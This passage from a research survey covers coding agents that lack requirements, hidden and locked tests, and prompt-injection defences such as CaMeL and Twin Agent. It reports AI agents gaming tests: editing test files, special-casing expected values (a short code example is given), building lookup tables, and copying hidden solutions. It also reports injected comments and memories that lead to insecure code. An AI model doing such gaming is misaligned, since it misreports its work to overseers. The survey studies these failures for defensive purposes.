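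The disguise works only if the answer doesn't depend on the real setting. Wang and colleagues say it is less suitable for factual questions, such as what a particular medicine does. For example, if the billing agent needs to know which currencies have no smaller unit, it can't find out by asking a question about graphics processors instead.

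## Experiments that remove part of the requirements

A coding agent that lacks a requirement may be able to ask a person inside the organisation instead of a remote model. Several research groups have tested how well this works by giving agents vague instructions. They mostly had careless clients in mind, but their results also indicate how much deliberate withholding harms an agent's work, because the agent receives the same text whether a client forgot to mention a contract clause or a lawyer removed it.

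Deliberate withholding should usually harm the agent's work less than careless omission, because the organisation can still provide whatever the agent needs most and warn it that something is missing. But the simulated clients in these experiments answer any question they can, whereas an organisation with a real secret may have to refuse. If it does, the results for agents that couldn't ask questions are the better guide. None of the studies measured leaks, so they cover only the right-hand side of the break-even rule.

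### Bug reports without the details

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions of all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They told it to describe the general problem but leave out enough detail that an agent could not solve it. In one description, GPT-4o kept the fact that a method failed on a certain kind of input but removed the method's name, `Header.fromstring`.

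Agents then worked with the full description, the short one, or the short one and a simulated user who had the full one. In the last setting, the prompt told the agent that the user was holding back details and required it to ask about them in no more than three rounds of questions.

Asking raised every model's success rate above what it achieved with the short description alone, by up to 74% in relative terms. No model did as well as it had with the full description.

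| Model | Problems solved after asking | Share of its full-information success | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | – | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | up to 80% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | up to 80% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 7% | 59% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% | 2.6 |

The success rates are approximate because they combine separate figures for runs where the agent learned which files to change and runs where it did not. Claude Sonnet 4's 89% implies that it solved about 69% of the problems with full information, so it lost about seven or eight points even with a clear warning and a cooperative user.

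The simulated user also knew which files needed changing. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67% of the problems where it got this information and 61% of the others, while DeepSeek-v2 solved 13% and 5%. The agents chose when to ask, so the two groups of problems may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that stronger agents depend less on being told what they can find in the code. An organisation can leave such facts out of its instructions with little effect on performance, but doing so doesn't hide them from the agent.

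### Agents seldom ask unless told to

When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore tested three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees, and gave each agent either the full or the short description. With the mildest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions for 44% of the short descriptions. When the prompt said that success depended on having all the details, it failed to ask for 18% of the short descriptions and asked unnecessary questions for 3% of the full ones.

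The same prompts worked badly with other models, so a general warning is useful only with some. Qwen 3 Coder produced no clarifying questions with any of the prompts. With the strongest prompt, Llama 3.1 produced them for more than 90% of the descriptions, whether or not anything was missing.

The harness also affects how often a model asks for clarification. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same small OpenAI model in two harnesses. The model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. They suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask.

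An organisation that withholds information deliberately knows what it removed, so it could give a more specific warning, such as "[fee withheld, ask the billing team]" in place of the fee. None of these studies tested such markers, and the next one prohibited them.

### HiL-Bench

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) adapted 300 tasks, half of them software problems and half requests for an SQL query. They planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total. Missing facts make up 42% of the gaps, such as the definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions. Of the three types, missing facts are the most like deliberate withholding.

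The agent gets a tool for asking a human questions, but a language model plays the human. The tool returns a stored answer if the question is about one of the planted gaps, and "irrelevant question" otherwise. The agent usually has to start work before it can see what is missing. When the researchers took away Claude Opus 4.6's access to the database and its documentation, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Hiding files as well as requirements may therefore make it harder for the agent to notice that a requirement is missing.

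The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Software, all facts given | Software, must ask | SQL, all facts given | SQL, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 86.0% | 5.3% |

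These losses are close to a worst case because of how Trinh and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a task only if models that couldn't ask questions solved it at most 5% of the time and at least one model could usually solve it when given all the facts. They also rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. In ordinary work, an agent could guess or look up many of the facts that an organisation removes.

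The number of gaps also matters, because the agent has to fill all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the SQL tasks, which have four on average. If it found each gap independently with that probability, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts on 36% of tasks, which is close to the 39.3% it actually solved. With only one gap, it would find it in 61% of single attempts. An organisation that withholds only one necessary fact per task should therefore see a much smaller drop in tasks solved than in these experiments.

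### Scoring the questions

The benchmark also scores how well an agent asks. Precision is the share of its questions that are about a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps it asks about. The score, called Ask-F1, is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each cover a different gap. Its precision is 4/50, or 8%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. The score is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, which is 14.5%. An agent that covered the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

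Ask-F1 suits a client who wants the agent to get the missing facts without wasting the client's time. When an organisation withholds facts deliberately, recall is also the share of those facts that it ends up disclosing. An irrelevant question wastes time but reveals nothing. Ask-F1 therefore rewards an agent for extracting secrets efficiently, so a study of deliberate withholding would have to measure disclosure separately.

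Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.7 questions per software task, and only about a quarter of its questions were relevant. If a person spent five minutes on each question, at $100 an hour, answering them would take about 24 minutes and cost about $39 per task. Language models played the clients in all the studies here, so none of them timed real people.

### Newer models ask better

Results have improved quickly. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench* leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 77% and GPT-6 Astra 65% on both kinds of task combined. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38% there but 24% in the paper, so the leaderboard's scores are best compared only with each other.

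Models that have few problems with the code itself still struggle when information is missing. Claude Opus 5 scores 57% on HiL-Bench, while Scale Labs reports that it scores 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of fully described software tasks. The benchmarks use different tasks, and half of HiL-Bench is SQL, so the gap is only a rough measure of the effect of missing information.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, provide a more direct comparison on larger projects. They based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent can question a simulated client for as long as it likes, but only before it starts to build. These are the shares of projects that passed every test:

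| Model | No questions | After questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the loss for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that could ask questions, with 67%, but the researchers didn't test it with complete requirements.

Part of the collapse in performance when the agent asks no questions probably comes from the tests, which start each program in a particular way and require its output in a particular form. The agent may not know either detail unless it asks. An organisation could supply such details without revealing anything sensitive.

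Disclosing a requirement also doesn't guarantee that the agent will understand it. Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers on 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. In those cases, an organisation would have given up the secret for little or no benefit.

In the original conversations for the Upwork jobs, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the period. Early questions may therefore cover much of what an agent needs. A person could review one early batch and decide what to disclose, which is easier than supervising an agent that may ask at any moment.

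### Which missing facts cost most

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which kinds of information an agent most needs. They sorted the contents of bug reports into six categories and had GPT-5 rewrite each report with one to three categories removed. An agent that couldn't ask questions, built on the open-weight model Seed OSS 36B, solved 23.7% of the problems when given 700 of these rewrites and 43.8% when given the full reports. This loss of nearly half is probably more typical than HiL-Bench's, because the researchers didn't select the problems for being impossible without the missing facts.

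They then estimated each category's importance with Shapley values, a game-theory method that averages the difference a category makes across combinations of the others.

| Category | Example | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 34.0% |
| Implementation details | Which function to change, and how | 18.4% |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 16.3% |
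| Steps to reproduce the bug | The command that triggers it | 14.3% |
| Expected behaviour | The correct output | 10.5% |
| External references | Documentation for another library | 6.5% |

The margins of error overlap, so the order is only a tendency. GPT-5 could also keep a vague description of the error or the expected behaviour if removing it entirely would make the report sound unnatural, which may have made these two categories look less important than they are.

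Still, the top of the list is encouraging for withholding, because an error message shows the agent where to look and is often less sensitive than the contract or customer record behind it. If the message contains a customer's name, a program can mask the name and leave the rest.

The researchers used these weights to train a small model to ask better questions. On 250 shortened reports, the agent solved 22.4% of the problems without questions, 36.8% with answers to the trained model's questions and 41.6% with the full report. The trained model asked an average of three questions per report, and the simulated user could answer only about 37% of them, or roughly one per report. These answers recovered three-quarters of the success lost by shortening the reports. GPT-5 asked five questions per report for about the same result. An organisation may be able to recover most of the loss while withholding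 much of the material, although one answer can contain several facts.

For agents that operate live systems, the most important fact may be which object to act on. Ji and colleagues gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting an old branch of a repository, and made the instructions vaguer step by step. Among runs in which the agent took action, 67.9% did the job without touching anything else when the instruction named the object exactly. When the instruction used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", only 8.6% did, and 75.1% changed a wrong object. Vagueness about what the user wanted done had a smaller effect, lowering safe completions from 50.9% to 29.4%.

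The models were mostly small and ran without any requests for human approval. But the result is a reason to prefer masking to redaction for such jobs, because a masked instruction like "delete BRANCH_7" still identifies one branch, while the redacted "delete the branch" leaves the agent to pick one.

### How a silent guess becomes wrong code

An agent that lacks a requirement can make an assumption instead. In one HiL-Bench run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges in a database, but it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Trinh and colleagues also found runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that a task was impossible with the information it had, then submitted an answer anyway. A user who saw only the finished query could not tell that either model had lacked information.

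Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, tried to find the stage at which such failures begin. They took 163 real requests for fixes and new features, without removing anything from them, and used the developers' finished code to work out which requirements each request left out. They found an average of 4.5 unstated requirements per task. For example, a user of the data-cleaning program OpenRefine complained that it wrongly removed spaces when importing tab-separated files, but didn't mention that it had to keep importing comma-separated files as before.

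The agents could not ask questions, and they solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. A language model then traced each failure to the earliest stage where the agent went wrong, and it agreed with human judges in 46 of 50 cases. The ranges cover 18 combinations of model and harness.

| Stage at which the run went wrong | Share of all runs |
|---|---|
| Understanding the requirements | 24.5–46.0% |
| Planning the change | 5.5–17.8% |
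| Writing the code | 7.4–37.4% |

Requirements were the largest source of failure for most combinations. The method favours this result somewhat, because it counts a run that goes wrong at several stages only towards the earliest. But the result also shows that tickets usually have gaps even when nothing is withheld. Withholding information adds more gaps, and the agent cannot tell the deliberate ones from the accidental ones.

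A wrong assumption can also affect later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of twenty requests drawn from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests in isolation completed only about half of the chains, because they built later work on mistakes they hadn't noticed. Asking the agents to review the code helped little, since they could barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code. The break-even rule can therefore greatly underestimate the damage from a failure that nobody discovers until ten more tasks depend on it.

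### Choosing which of three facts to release

An organisation therefore has to choose between letting the agent guess, which may produce wrong code, and giving it information that the provider will also receive. It can make this choice separately for each fact. Under the break-even rule, releasing a fact is justified when the added success outweighs the expected harm from a leak.

Suppose the payment company removes three items from the billing ticket, and the agent's chance of success falls by 20 percentage points. The items are the fact that the total was a hundred times too low (error information), how the client's negotiated fee enters the calculation (an implementation detail), and a link to the client's contract (an external reference). *Asking What Matters* gives these categories weights of 34.0, 18.4 and 6.5, which add up to 58.9. Dividing the 20 points in proportion to the weights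 gives the first item 20 × 34.0/58.9, or about 11.5 points. If the fix is worth $500, removing that item lowers the expected value of the agent's work by about $58.

The harm estimate uses invented figures. It assumes that each released fact has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking, and that a leak would cost $10,000 for the error, $500,000 for the fee and $300,000 for the contract link.

| Fact | Added success | Value of releasing it | Expected harm | Decision |
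|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total was a hundred times too low | 11.5 points | $58 | $1 | Release |
| How the fee enters the calculation | 6.2 points | $31 | $50 | Withhold |
| Link to the contract | 2.2 points | $11 | $30 | Withhold |

Releasing only the first fact recovers 58% of the lost success with about 1% of the expected harm. The benefit and harm of releasing the fee are more evenly balanced. The company might get most of the $31 with little of the harm by telling the agent only that each client pays a percentage on top of the amount.

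The weights are averages for one fairly weak model on public Python projects, so they are useful only for choosing where to start. Of the three facts in this ticket, a strong agent might need only the size of the error. An agent can also infer some facts from others. For example, the size of the error suggests that the currency has no cents.

Waiting for the agent to ask about a missing fact doesn't necessarily give a better result than releasing it at the start. If the agent asks 35% of the time, roughly the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks, the company gets about 35% of the benefit for 35% of the expected harm, and somebody has to answer the questions. A fact worth releasing is then worth releasing at the start. Waiting makes sense if the agent asks mainly when the task depends on the fact, as Claude Sonnet 4 partly did in *Ambig-SWE*. Even a question the company refuses to answer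 is useful, because it identifies work that a person should do or check.

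## Experiments that hide tests or untrusted text from the agent

The experiments described so far withheld material that a provider or a thief might want. Organisations also hide tests from an agent so that it can't write code merely to pass them, and untrusted text so that it can't obey instructions hidden there. The provider can usually still see everything, so the benefit to measure is a reduction in misuse rather than disclosure.

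### Gaming the tests

Suppose a test for the invented billing bug checks that Tanuma's invoice comes to ¥48,912. An agent could pass it like this:

```python
def invoice_total(client, amount, currency):
    if amount == 48000 and currency == "JPY":
        return 48912
    return round(amount / 100 * (1 + FEES[client]), 2)
```

All other yen invoices would still be one hundredth of the correct amount. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is hard to count because someone has to judge whether each odd line is a cheat or a clumsy but genuine fix.

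Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided that judgment in *ImpossibleBench* by making tests contradict the written description of each problem. They used problems from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming puzzles. In one version they changed a single expected value, so that a test might require a function to report that 7 is not a prime number. In the other they kept the correct test and added a second one that required a different answer. A solution that follows the description fails these tests, so any agent that passes has cheated. The researchers told the agents not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

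GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench problems with one changed value and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench puzzles with one changed value. An honest agent would fail these tasks, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an agent cheats when the tests are sound.

The models used four methods. They edited the tests, wrote special cases like the one above, created objects that compare as equal to anything, or counted a test's calls to a function so that the function could return a different result the second time. On the contradictory SWE-bench tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test files. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods fairly often.

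### Hiding the tests or locking them

Zhong and colleagues then changed the agents' access to the SWE-bench tests. When the tests were hidden, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable problems. When the agents could read the tests but not change them, legitimate success recovered, and cheating fell by less than it had with hidden tests. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests. It can't stop an agent from writing code that special-cases the tests, because that only requires reading them.

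The experiment's design accounts for part of the fall to near zero, because an agent can hardly match a wrong expected value it has never seen. Hiding the tests removes the means of cheating, whether or not the agent would still have tried. That is enough for an organisation that only wants to prevent this kind of cheating, but it isn't evidence that the agent has become more honest.

The loss of legitimate success has at least two possible causes. Tests often contain requirements that the description omits, as they did for the Upwork jobs. Some tests are also so narrow that they reject correct solutions, which is partly why OpenAI no longer uses SWE-bench Verified to evaluate its models. An agent will adapt to such a test if it can read it, but otherwise it can fail with correct code. To the extent that this happened, the experiment overstates the harm from hiding tests.

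Some remedies take less effort than hiding material from the agent. Zhong and colleagues tried stricter instructions, and separately gave agents a way to stop and hand the task to a person. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) added one sentence telling Claude Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for the tests.

| Remedy | Model | Impossible tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
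| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 55% | 50% |
| A way to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 54% | 9% |
| A way to stop and ask for a person | o3 | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 49% | 12% |
| One sentence against special cases | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one changed value | 37% | 2% |

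Instructions worked far better on short puzzles than on repairs to real projects. The option to stop reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1 than in the two OpenAI models. Ghosh's sentence didn't reduce honest successes, and even the simple statement "This session is recorded." cut cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 6. An organisation should probably try these remedies before hiding its tests, though instructions are less reliable than hiding the test file.

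Ghosh's study also gives more recent cheating rates. Across both kinds of impossible LiveCodeBench task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7%, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. Haiku is the smallest of the three and Opus the largest, so cheating did not consistently rise or fall with a model's strength. Every cheat was a special case written into the code, which a read-only rule would not have prevented. In 16 of 55 cheats, the agent read the test file, noticed the contradiction and put the special case into its first version of the code, before it had run any tests. Earlier failures did not predict cheating.

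### Hiding tests to catch gaming

Hiding every test is meant to deter the agent from gaming them. An organisation can instead show the agent one set of tests and keep a second set hidden to check the finished code. The agent can still write a special case to pass the visible tests, but the hidden tests can show that the code is wrong. A hidden test with an invoice in Korean won would expose the cheat in the billing function. The agent has the visible tests to work with, so the main drawback is the work of writing the second set.

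Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this with 30 large tasks. The smallest is a program that reads the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features that the description already requires to work together. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The measure is

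gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model scored near the maximum on the visible tests, but the gaps were often large and tended to grow with the size of the task. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor predictor for any single task. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

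In the most blatant case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers there. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the program supervising the run discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

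Deliberate cheats like this were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but failed in combination with others. One database, for example, passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden pass rates as reward hacking, but an honest agent with limited skill would produce the same result. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as it fits gaming. The organisation has a broken database in either case, but hiding tests can't make the agent more capable.

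Showing the agent more tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task shrank from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. An organisation that holds back tests may therefore be withholding some that the agent could have learned from.

### How many examples to show

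Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In the tasks that started from scratch, the builder received a written requirement and two visible example cases, and the agent it delivered was then tested on six hidden cases. Eleven runs finished with at least 90 points out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. One of the delivered agents had the answers to its two visible cases written into its code.

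Fitting the visible cases doesn't explain all of that difference. The hidden cases covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out. Of the hidden-case runs that Wang and colleagues traced, 58% produced no valid result, nearly always because the delivered agent crashed or ran out of time. Another group of tasks, in which the builders had to improve a working agent, gives a cleaner comparison because its visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The builders raised the agent's score by 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones, so most of the apparent improvement didn't carry over.

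Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the builder sees fewer examples, or none. They used two tasks and built each agent three times. These are the average scores on hidden cases:

| Task | No visible cases | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate scientific PDFs | 0.0 | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| Turn documents into slides | 4.2 | 33.5 | 15.2 |

Hiding every example lowered the score by about 30 points, and showing more than two did not help. With only three builds per condition, the drop from 33.5 to 15.2 could be partly luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the 30-point drop. These results suggest giving the agent a couple of examples to show what form the work should take and keeping the rest for checking.

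### When hidden tests are worth writing

Another way to catch gaming is to have a language model read the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared this method with hidden tests on problems from LiveCodeBench. The model was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Ghosh's judging model also caught all 55 cheats on LiveCodeBench. But in Zhong and colleagues' experiment on SWE-bench, Claude models caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating. In one case the agent justified a cheat as "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted the explanation. Hidden tests are therefore probably most valuable in large projects, where a plausible excuse is harder to check, although a 2026 judge might do better than those models.

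The agent must also be unable to access the hidden tests. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a run on SWE-bench Pro, another set of repair tasks, in which the official repair and the hidden tests were both in the container where the agent worked. The agent found them, ran the tests and submitted a copy of the official repair. It is safer to copy the agent's finished code into a fresh container that the agent never sees and run the hidden tests there, as Ghosh did.

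Even then, hidden tests become less effective if the organisation repeatedly tells the agent which ones failed and asks it to try again. The agent can begin to fit its code to those tests too, and after enough rounds they are effectively no longer hidden.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Unlike the organisation's own tests, emails, web pages and public bug reports come from outsiders, who can plant instructions in them for the agent to follow. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because the model receives the user's request and the outsider's text in the same context and can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't.

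One defence is to split the work between two models. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed that one model should plan and act without ever seeing untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but has no power to act. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds checks on the data that passes through the system. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. Suppose a user at the payment company asks an assistant to send Tanuma's corrected invoice to the address given in Tanuma's latest email:

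1. The planning model receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which finds the email, extracts the address and sends the invoice there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter gives the email to the second model, which extracts the address but can't use any tools.
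4. The interpreter stores the address as a variable that the planning model never sees. It tags every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the organisation's policy. It can refuse to send the invoice to anyone who isn't on the invoice's list of permitted readers.

Willison's original pattern protects the plan but not the data. A hostile email couldn't add a step that deletes the company's files, but it could get the second model to return an attacker's address, and the invoice would go there. The tags are meant to prevent this. Willison (2025) welcomed the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after what he called "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years.

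The protection covers only the data that the policy requires to be trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that, in a system of this kind, no change to the untrusted text could have altered a value that passes the check for trusted data. In its example, the policy requires an email's subject and body to be trusted but lets the recipient's address come from untrusted text. An attacker who can't change the message may therefore still be able to change who receives it.

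Untrusted text can also influence which part of a plan runs. If a program issues a refund when an email contains a complaint and otherwise files the email, the sender can choose which of the two happens but can't add a third option. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains this limit for a version with several agents.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, chat, travel and banking tasks in which some of the text that tools return contains hostile instructions. In the latest version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

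Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss in *Twin Agent* with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, which solved 61.9% of the tasks without a defence and 30.9% with CaMeL. To save money, they let the planning model try only three times instead of ten, but they put the original paper's figure for CaMeL at only about 35%, so the retries explain little of the loss. The choice of model seems to matter more, probably because a weaker model more often fails to write a correct program for data it can't see.

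In return, none of the attacks succeeded against CaMeL, while 41.5% succeeded against the undefended agent.

### Why advance plans suit software badly

Hu and colleagues object that a plan written in advance doesn't suit software work. A coding agent reads some files, runs a command, sees it fail and revises its diagnosis. A planner without access to the bug report or the failing test can't specify in advance which files to open. CaMeL's program can include branches, but someone would have to anticipate them. The argument is convincing for debugging but weaker for routine jobs such as updating a version number in every file. Hu and colleagues did not run CaMeL on coding tasks, so they have not measured how much performance it would lose there.

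Their alternative, Twin Agent, also splits the work but lets a little information through at every step. In the coding version, the untrusted text is the bug report. An Explore Agent reads the report and the repository but can't run commands. A Safe Agent can run commands and edit the code but never sees the report. Before each of the Safe Agent's steps, the Explore Agent reviews what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters, such as "Yen totals are 100 times too low. Check how invoice_total divides by 100." A detector blocks hints that look like attacks.

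The idea is that a useful hint can be short, because the two agents already share most of what they know, whereas a successful attack on a strong model usually needs a long text. Hu and colleagues tested this idea on 232 problems from SWE-bench Lite whose bug reports contained planted instructions to create or delete a file. All three designs used GPT-5.2.

| Design | Problems solved | Attacks that succeeded |
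|---|---|---|
| One agent that reads everything | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Two agents, no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

The middle row is for an agent that had to fix a bug without a description of it. With hints of 100 characters at a time, the agent did as well as one with the whole report. Over a long task, the hints may give the Safe Agent much of the report's content, but it never needs to see the original wording. On AgentDojo, Twin Agent solved 62.9% of the tasks and 0.1% of the attacks succeeded. Task success fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on the chat tasks but rose on the other three kinds.

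Hu and colleagues then designed an attack specifically for Twin Agent that took complete control of the Explore Agent's hints. It succeeded on 11 of the 232 problems, or 4.7%. When they repeated those 11 runs five times each, the attack never succeeded again, so its successes seem to depend on chance. An organisation that processes thousands of reports could still see some attacks succeed. Unlike CaMeL, Twin Agent has no formal guarantee, and a better attack might do more damage. Twin Agent also costs about twice as much to run as a single agent.

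The break-even rule shows roughly when that cost is worthwhile. Suppose, using invented figures, that one bug report in 10,000 contains an attack and that a successful attack costs $100,000. The expected harm per report is $9.70 with a 97% attack success rate and $0.47 with Twin Agent's 4.7%. Since the two designs solve about the same number of problems, Twin Agent pays for itself if the second agent adds less than about $9 per report. A team that only reads bug reports from its own staff would face far fewer attacks and might not need it.

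### Context that makes code less secure

Twin Agent's Safe Agent still reads the whole repository, which may also contain text from strangers. In *Hidden in the Comments*, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) studied comments that ask for insecure code. An outsider could leave such comments in a library or shared file. They gave ten open-weight models unfinished programs containing these comments and asked for an ordinary completion. Depending on the model, between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completions had a security weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary tasks without such comments.

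The ordinary tasks used different programs, so the comments may not account for the whole difference, but a difference this large is unlikely to come from the programs alone. The models were small, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and ran without the protections of a commercial coding tool. Larger models weren't safer within that range, but the results can't be extended to the strongest models of late 2026. The best detector missed about a third of the insecure completions when it checked the code afterwards.

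An organisation could remove comments from outside code before its agent reads the code. This would also remove explanations that the agent might need, and Munir and colleagues didn't test it.

The harmful text can also come from the developer. Some assistants keep a long-term memory of their users' preferences. A developer who turns off a security check while debugging may ask the assistant to remember that choice, and the assistant may apply it months later to code that goes to customers. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, stored such preferences in ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok, then gave the assistants programming tasks in new sessions. The share of code with vulnerabilities rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the programming language. Warnings did not increase as much as vulnerabilities did, and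 only 2.3% of ChatGPT's answers mentioned the stored preference.

Chen and colleagues compared ways to keep insecure preferences stored in an agent's memory from making its code less secure. Stating security requirements in the request, or storing them in memory, lowered the share of vulnerable code by 19.7 to 33.6 percentage points, but the share of programs that worked fell by as much as 15.9 points. Filtering the insecure preferences out of memory worked better. It caught every risky entry they tested and returned the code to its usual level of security.

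The filter has a drawback, because in most settings the assistants wrote more working programs with the insecure preferences than without them. That advantage may not exist outside the experiment, because the researchers took each preference from an insecure reference solution to the same task, so it also hinted at how to solve it.

A detail in the request can make the code less secure even when it has nothing to do with the programming. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the request contained nothing politically sensitive. The figure rose to 27.2% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not establish the cause, but it may be a side effect of training the model to follow official Chinese positions. For a customer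 in Tibet, removing the location from the request would have kept it private and made vulnerable code less likely. In the break-even rule, s₀ − s₁ is negative here, so withholding the detail is worthwhile even if it would never have leaked.

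## What deployed coding agents show

Most of the experiments used public code, so a leak would have harmed nobody. Organisations that run agents on confidential material risk harm from leaks, but they rarely measure how much worse the agent works when that material is withheld. Their records are better evidence of which rules they can enforce and how much trouble those rules cause in daily work.

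### A compiler that may read what the agent may not

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Roy, a researcher at the University of Iowa, uses Claude Code on a flow solver, a program that calculates how fluids move. The agent edits the solver, compiles it, and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its edits.

These solvers usually combine an open-source base with a research group's own formulas for how materials behave and react. The group may want to keep the formulas secret until it publishes them. Some formulas come under licences that let the group publish its results but not share the algorithms.

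The compiler needs the files that hold these formulas to build the solver, but if the agent reads them, the harness sends their contents to the provider. Roy therefore wanted a rule that let the compiler, but not the agent, open the files. He accepted two smaller disclosures to keep the solver working. An error message can include a line from a protected file, and the finished program contains the formulas' numerical constants.

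Roy had four ways to control what the agent read:

| Mechanism | What its rules can refer to |
|---|---|
| The container, an isolated environment in which the agent runs | A user account and the folders it can reach |
| The harness's permission rules | The text of a command, or a file's path |
| The harness's sandbox around shell commands | A file's path |
| A file of written instructions to the agent | Anything, including purpose, but nothing enforces it |

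None of the three enforceable mechanisms can refer to the program that is reading the file.

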